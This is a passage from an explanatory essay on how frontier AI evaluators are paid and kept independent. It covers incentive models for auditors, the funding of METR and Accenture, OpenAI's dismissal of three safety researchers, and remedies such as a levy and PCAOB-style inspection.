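The first row matters most. When companies know in advance that an auditor is good, they act safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses what it invested in good methods. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because it is paid only for catching unsafe companies, and the good auditor has none to catch. With the refundable payment, the good auditor earns 0.2 for having deterred the company, and the poor one has to return its payment. Investing is worthwhile as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of good methods.

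Even with the refundable payment, some auditors are poor. Once companies behave safely regardless of the auditor's quality, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Bova and his co-authors also find that good auditors can do harm where risks are low, by slowing companies down when faster development would be better for society.

Several of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes good auditors can avoid them. The benefits in the model also shrink when there are around 10 companies instead of 50. The government also has to find out what the auditor missed and decide whether the auditor should have caught it. After the Hugging Face attack, it would have been unfair to take money back from an evaluator who had seen only the finished AI model, not the test environment.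 Auditors might not enter a business in which one such decision could ruin them.

Gujarat's second-year bonus avoids some of these difficulties because it rewarded auditors for accuracy, whether their findings were favourable or unfavourable. But it requires someone to repeat the measurements.

Bova and his co-authors add that reputation can work like a bounty. If evaluators win donations and future work mainly by exposing something alarming, they have little reason to keep improving tests that find nothing.

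### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR accepts no money from AI companies or their staff and is funded mainly by donations. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risk, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Several METR staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

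Critics say developers' money reaches METR anyway. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Anthropic shares donated by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos says it has not checked the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, has written that the shares did not literally go to that organisation.

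Even if Bass is right about the money, the link would do harm only if a foundation that owns Anthropic shares cared about their price and could influence METR's findings. Donors who worry about AI catastrophe might equally prefer frightening findings. The two suspected biases point in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. METR could reduce both suspicions by publishing how much each donor gives.

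Accenture's position is very different because Anthropic pays directly for its evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

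The main threat to Accenture's independence is probably its business of helping clients adopt Claude, which a damning safety report would hurt. NPR points out that Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases about the evaluation didn't address this conflict. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar one. The evaluation fees are probably a smaller threat. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion in annual revenue that Accenture reports. A small non-profit that depended on one developer for half its income would be in a much weaker position.

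Other commercial testers are harder to judge because their contracts are mostly confidential. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". At present they can take money either from donors, who may lose interest, or from the companies they test.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also weaken an audit by making its staff afraid to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026 may have had that effect. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

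OpenAI accuses the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a public statement in which OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also says it keeps most details of employment matters private.

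The researchers say these reasons are a pretext. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, and Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Her account supports OpenAI's statement that the accusations concerned more than outside evaluators, but it isn't evidence that they were fair.

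METR declined to comment to NPR, and OpenAI has published no evidence, so the dispute remains unresolved.

In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let staff talk openly with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz replies in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that staff would be convinced only by an action the company would be unlikely to take if it were insincere.

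Balesni's worst fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That did not happen, as METR was one of the four assessors in November. The dismissals may have a longer-lasting effect on staff. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

The law gives limited protection to employees who talk to evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients.

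### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy | The auditor's income no longer comes from the company it examines | The company still controls access |
| Assignment by a third party | The company can't pick the gentlest auditor | Few qualified teams, and scope still open to negotiation |
| A right to publish | The company can't bury a bad finding | Redactions, and staff who won't talk |
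| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't hope for a job next month at the company they examine | Even fewer people in a small field |
| Inspection of auditors | Somebody checks whether the audit was any good | A need for inspectors with the same rare skills |

The most detailed plan for a levy comes from Koivula and Tlaie in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company for 2025. A separate non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. If an experienced evaluator costs $1 million a year, the levy would pay for 10 to 50 evaluators per developer. Because the levy is based on spending rather than sales, a developer that kept its best model for internal use would still have to pay. But a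 voluntary fund would have the same free-riding problem as audits themselves, so contributions would probably have to be required by law.

Publication rights do the most to make an audit's quality visible. In the example at the start of this section, a shallow audit earns 9 and a thorough one 5 if 30% of customers can tell them apart. If candid reports raise that share to 60%, the shallow audit earns only 3.

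Cooling-off periods are the hardest to apply strictly. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. A ban of several months on moving between an evaluator and a company it has just assessed seems reasonable, but a lifetime ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

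American finance relies heavily on inspecting auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects the largest auditing firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine auditors or ban them from the work. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the PCAOB. Those companies still pay their own auditors, but the 2002 law gave independent board members the choice of auditor and barred auditors from selling their clients many kinds of consulting. An AI evaluator under similar rules couldn't also have a large business promoting the developer's products.

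The PCAOB's record shows that inspecting auditors is useful but not enough. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors deliberately select risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, but the figure is high for a mature profession two decades after the reform. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that included this misconduct.

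AI evaluation has no body that inspects evaluators. An inspector could start by reading unredacted reports, re-running a sample of tests and checking whether the published summary matches the evidence. The field is so small that an inspector could visit most evaluators every year.

### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

Some people who want better audits still think it would be a mistake to demand full independence now. The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supports their view. The *AI Safety Index* listed seven outside testers for the model, and OpenAI named only the British and American government institutes as free of financial ties to the company. A strict ban on such ties would have left only those two, and neither could have replaced all the specialists.

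Strict rules could also concentrate influence among a few auditors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to The Straits Times. If METR were one of the only private groups to qualify, audits across the industry would share its blind spots.

Many useful rules for audits wouldn't disqualify any auditors. Evaluators can disclose who pays them, refuse fees that depend on the findings, and say publicly when a developer gave them too little time. Developers can promise in writing not to punish staff who answer an evaluator's questions. Some developers would dislike these rules, but that objection is separate from the concern that there are too few auditors. Banning developers from paying their auditors would reduce auditing capacity, so a ban makes more sense once a levy or public money can replace the lost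 income.

Waiting could make a temporary compromise permanent. Most large American companies were choosing and paying their own auditors by the 1920s, but Congress didn't create a body to inspect those auditors until 2002. Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors for almost 20 years. An end date would make a looser arrangement for AI easier to defend.
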